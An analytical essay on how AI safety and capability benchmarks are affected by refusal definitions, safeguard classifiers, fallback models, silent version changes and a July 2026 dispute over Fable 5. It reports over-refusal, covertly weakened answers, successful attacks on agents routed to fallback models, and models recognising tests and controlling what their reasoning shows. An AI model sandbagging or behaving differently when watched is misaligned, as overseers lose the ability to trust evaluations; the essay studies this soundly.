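Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index, a broader outside measure, on 1 December. The index combines four public tests with a new adversarial one and covers both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. Developers can train on the public prompts, so the adversarial test is the part most likely to show whether a model still refuses harmful requests when the wording is unfamiliar.

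### Who should decide what counts as harmful

All of these rates depend on someone's definition of harm. Developers normally use their own policies, for decent reasons. They see how people misuse their products, they carry much of the blame when something goes wrong, and a test based on the policy shows whether the model does what they intended. They can also draw distinctions that a general list would miss, such as when the right answer depends on who is asking. For example, OpenAI applies stricter limits to users it believes are under 18 and has trained Astra to refuse more when it flags a user as high-risk.

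A model can follow a bad policy perfectly. thezvi objects that OpenAI's measures for mental health and self-harm check only whether an answer broke the rules, when what matters is whether it helped or harmed the person. A curt refusal followed by a helpline number might pass such a test and still leave someone worse off. Judging the effect on the user would be better in principle, but testers rarely know the outcome, so they would have to rely on experts, who may disagree.

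Such a disagreement could arise over answers about drugs. Anthropic marked some of these answers as failures because they offered more practical detail than it thought harm reduction justified. Someone who works with drug users might accept more detail and consider part of the recent decline in Claude's safe-response rate an improvement. Readers can't judge that from the rate alone. They would need to see the answers, or at least separate results for each subject.

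RefusalBench uses official lists of dangerous organisms rather than any developer's policy. That makes its categories easy to reproduce, but the lists classify organisms, and most of the harm depends on what someone wants to do with them. The dual-use prompts are framed as legitimate research, and work on a treatment may well involve a dangerous pathogen, so counting refusals of these prompts as correct is a judgment call.

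Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 control prompts that plainly ask for harm and have no medical or defensive purpose. Their published rates make it possible to recalculate J on the view that a model should refuse only those 15 and help with all 141 others:

| Model | J if it should refuse dual-use prompts | J if it should refuse only the 15 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
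| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Gemini's score rises from 0.13 to 0.88, and its rank from fifth to first, when the same answers are scored with dual-use requests counted as harmless instead of harmful. It refused 96% of the control prompts and only 7.8% of the rest, which shows either excellent judgment or a serious gap in its safeguards, depending on how dangerous the dual-use requests are. Opus 4.7 does worse than Opus 4.6 under both definitions, so the claim that it became less discerning on this test holds either way. Fifteen prompts are too few to rank the leading models precisely, but sampling explains little of the change in Gemini's score.

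Evaluators could publish results under more than one definition, as in this table, and let readers choose. To choose, readers would need to know what the requests were, but some are too dangerous to print. Weidener and colleagues withhold the text of the 15 controls and publish the selection rules, each model's results and a digital fingerprint of every prompt. A researcher with approved access can use the fingerprints to confirm that the text is unchanged. Everyone else has to trust the prompt writers' judgment that a model should refuse these requests.

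## Whether the tested system is the one users get

Developers add a system prompt to the model and use safeguard classifiers to screen each request, so a refusal may come from a classifier rather than the model. Anthropic says the classifiers on Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival.

Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests in Anthropic's own apps, while API customers got a refusal unless they had switched on a fallback. With Fable 5.2, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, but API customers still have to configure the fallback. Two customers can therefore send the same flagged request to Fable 5.2, and one may get an answer from an older model while the other gets a refusal.

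### Scores for the bare model and for the product

Developers publish some scores for the model alone and others for the whole service. OpenAI runs its main safety tests on Astra without system-level safeguards, to make sure that the model's own behaviour is acceptable. It also runs its jailbreak tests without the production classifiers. But it kept its protections for teenagers switched on in the tests for users under 18.

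Anthropic, by contrast, mostly leaves the safeguards on for Fable's capability benchmarks. But it switched them off to measure the refusal rates in the Opus 5 card, so neither company follows a single rule.

Anyone worried about an attacker who gets past the classifiers needs the score for the bare model, while a customer needs the score for the product. The two are easy to mix up in launch tables. In the Fable 5.2 column for Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic prints 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. Comparing the 75.3% with Fable 5.1's 52.6% would overstate the improvement customers get by 0.7 points.

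### Fable against Mythos

Fable and Mythos come close to a controlled experiment on what safeguards cost, because the weights are the same. These are some of the scores Anthropic has published for both:

| Version | Test | Mythos | Fable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5 |
| 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |
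| 5.2 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 75.3% | 74.6% | 0.7 |

The tests differ, so the small gap for 5.2 doesn't prove that the safeguards have become more precise.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has no cybersecurity tasks; its tasks include physics simulation, formal proofs and speeding up graphics processors. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, quotes Anthropic's footnote, which attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The gap of 5.1 points equals between three and four of the test's 66 tasks. The word "earlier" suggests that Anthropic ran the test before it finished the safeguards it shipped. If so, 55.8% may be slightly too low even as a score for the product.

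paddo calls the gap real because the standard error is about two points per model. That is a little too confident. If the two scores are independent, the gap is only 1.8 standard errors. Anthropic's explanation is better evidence than the totals, because the company can see which tasks the classifier stopped.

Digital Applied reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. If those trials account for the whole 3.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, their success rate was about 18 points lower than it would have been without the fallback. But Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the full test, only 5.3 points below Mythos 5. Either Mythos 5 was unusually far ahead on the tasks that triggered the fallback, or switching models partway through a task itself lowers the success rate.

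On two other tests, OSWorld and AutomationBench, Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 a zero for every task on which the safeguards intervened. A classifier that interrupts fewer tasks therefore raises a new version's score even if the weights stay the same. This could explain part of Fable 5.2's 20-point gain on AutomationBench. The part is probably small, since business workflows should rarely look like cyberattacks, but confirming that would require the number of interrupted tasks.

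In broader testing the effect seems to be small. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, fallback models wrote 4% of the output tokens. Opus 5 scored 63 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 66. If the fallback models also handled 4% of the work, and did it as well as Opus 5 usually does, they would have lowered Fable 5.1's score by about a tenth of a point. The loss would be larger if the flagged tasks were the ones where Fable 5.1 has its largest lead over Opus 5.

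### When the fallback is the weaker defence

Safeguards don't always make a product safer than the model without them. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measured "slightly less aligned" than Mythos 5.1 alone. The older models that Fable fell back to answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

paddo collects the figures from the system card's tests of attacks on agents, which Anthropic ran with production safeguards on for the first time. With one strong attacker, the safeguards sent 64% of requests to a fallback model, and every successful attack came from those. None of the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 gave itself led to a successful attack. In a test of computer use, 21 of the 29 successful attacks ran on a fallback.

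paddo concludes that the riskiest-looking requests go to the least robust model. That seems right for attacks that hijack a customer's agent, where a less capable model can still leak a password. It is less of a worry when the user is the attacker and wants expert help with an exploit, because Opus 4.8 has less to give. The 2,826 clean answers also flatter Fable somewhat. The classifier had already removed the requests that looked most dangerous, so Fable and Opus didn't face the same attacks.

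It is hard to compare versions using these figures. In a test with another attacker, which targeted coding agents, Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5 and 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1. Comparing the two Fable versions on that test would therefore mostly mean comparing two sets of Opus 4.8 answers.

### How to score a refused task

An ordinary benchmark counts a refusal as a failure. Vals AI published Fable 5's results in June both that way and with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*:

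| Test | With fallback | Refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (all areas) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On GPQA Diamond, the choice moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th, with a score of 55.56%. Chemistry and biology make up 57% of the questions, so a classifier that blocked them all would have capped the score at 43%. Some must therefore have got through. The lower score roughly reflects what a chemist using the API without a fallback would have experienced, but almost nothing about the model's knowledge of chemistry can be inferred from it.

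Testers can also leave the affected tasks out. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5. With the diverted tasks included, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. The first comparison is a fairer measure of the model itself, while the second better reflects what customers get. A drawback of leaving tasks out is that the developer's classifier then determines which tasks are in the test.

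Tests of dangerous ability need the opposite correction. If a model knows how to fix a failed virus experiment but declines to explain it, scoring the refusal as a failure would make the model look safer to release than it is. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes in these tests, which gives an upper limit on what the model can do. Its results for Astra, with the expert scores it uses as warning thresholds:

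| Biology test | Threshold | Score as measured | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (published lab methods) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished methods) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The correction changes the verdict only on tacit knowledge. That test has 60 questions, so the percentages imply that Astra got 38 right, got six wrong, and refused or only partly answered 16. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI, leaves refused questions out of its own scores. Doing the same here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

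An upper limit is useful for deciding on safeguards, but it can badly mislead someone comparing two versions. Suppose both versions know 80% of the answers, but the old one refuses nothing and the new one refuses 16 of the 60 questions. The score falls from 80% to 59% if refusals count as failures, and rises to 85% if they count as successes. Added caution alone can therefore look like a loss of knowledge or a gain in dangerous knowledge, depending on how refusals are scored. OpenAI warns about this, saying that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests and attributing the very large jumps mostly to safety training.

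Testing a helpful-only version avoids the guesswork, but that version may differ from the released model in other ways. On one test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, OpenAI's helpful-only model scored 0.35 and Astra scored 0.40, and OpenAI reports the higher of the two.

### The dispute over Fable 5 in July 2026

Fable 5 came back on 1 July after a suspension of almost three weeks, and users soon said that Anthropic had weakened it. BridgeMind, which runs the BridgeBench benchmark, retested the model and reported that its score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. According to paddo, the retest showed within a day that the weights were the same and that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

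Anthropic had already announced the likely cause. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government had responded with export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the day before the model returned, describes a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests "during routine coding and debugging tasks" and send them to Opus 4.8. It said it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and had made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

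Rerouting certainly happened, but it can hardly explain a 60-point fall by itself. Even if every task had gone to Opus 4.8, that model would have had to score 25.9 where Fable 5 had scored 86.2. On Mercor's software engineering test, the two models were only about 20 points apart in June. A more likely explanation is that many blocked or interrupted tasks counted as failures. If each of them scored zero and nothing else changed, the classifier would have had to stop about 70% of the work that Fable 5 used to get right. The 25.9 would then mostly measure how often the classifier intervened on BridgeMind's particular tasks, and with a small set of tasks it would be a poor guide to how often it intervenes on other users' work.

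An outside test also can't prove that the weights were unchanged, because outsiders can't see them. The best evidence comes from Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, which breaks the results down by type of work:

| Type of work | June | July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting software systems (APEX-SWE) | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 |
| Debugging from system logs and similar data (APEX-SWE) | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 |
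| Professional services (APEX-Agents, 480 tasks) | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

Weaker weights would probably have lowered all three scores, but almost the whole loss was in debugging, where Anthropic had said the new classifier would make mistakes. The product had become worse at some programming work, as users had said. Anthropic had also substituted a weaker model, as some suspected, but only for the flagged requests.

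Anthropic said it would notify users of each model switch, which is more useful to a person at a screen than in an automated test. In June, Claude Code had recorded switches in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had produced the answer.

### One name, several products

The July classifier was only one of the changes to Fable 5 in its first two months:

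| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Released Fable 5, with hidden limits on help with advanced AI development |
| 10 June | Said it would make those limits visible |
| 1 July | Restored access with the stricter cybersecurity classifier |
| 7 August | Introduced a new biology classifier that flags fewer harmless requests |

The hidden limits would have been the hardest for a tester to detect. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about tasks such as building the systems used to train large models, with no notice to the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card and estimated that it affected 0.03% of traffic, but apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" after AI researchers protested. Although the limits affected little ordinary traffic,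 a benchmark made up of AI research tasks could have triggered them on almost every question, and the tester would have mistaken the weakened answers for the model's full ability.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Requests that the classifier still flagged went to Opus 5, rather than to Opus 4.8 as in June. Either change could have raised Fable 5's score on a biology benchmark between June and August without any change to its weights.

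The older model in a comparison table may also have changed since its release. OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models in the Astra card "may reflect later versions of those models" and may differ from those it published at launch. The GPT-5.6 Sol in that card may therefore not be the version customers first received. The latest Sol is the right comparison for a customer deciding whether to switch today, but if OpenAI improved Sol after launch, the table understates the company's progress since then.

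Outside testers often get a new model before the developer has finished it, so the version they test may not be the one users get. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a "near-final" version of Astra for three days.

Fixed version names solve part of this problem. Researchers could compare GPT-4's behaviour in March and June 2023 because they had access to both versions. A name such as claude-fable-5-2 identifies a release, but it doesn't specify the classifier, the system prompt or the fallback model. Developers could number those too, and testers could print the numbers beside each score. Until they do, the date of the run is the best substitute.

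Running the same tasks regularly shows whether the service has changed. Suppose a company runs 200 of its own tasks every month, and one month the service fails 20 tasks it used to pass and passes eight it used to fail. The score has dropped by 6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The company can then check which model answered the 20 failed tasks. If Opus answered 15 of them, the classifier is the likely cause. Running an open model on the company's own computers at the same time would help to rule out a fault in the harness or the grader, since nobody else can change that model's weights.

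If the logs show no fallback, the developer may have changed the weights, the system prompt or the way it runs the model, and only the developer can say which. Some organisations can't run such checks. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, declined to run its private tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days.

### When the model recognises a test

Even with the right weights and safeguards, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI compares such results to those from a contaminated benchmark. In OpenAI's simulation of staff coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol in cases where neither model showed this awareness, so awareness expressed in their written reasoning doesn't explain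 Astra's lead.

Models may also recognise a test without saying so, which is harder to rule out, particularly because OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Apollo Research saw explicit awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Astra's runs at xhigh effort and 50.6% at max. Given those rates and the short testing period, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.
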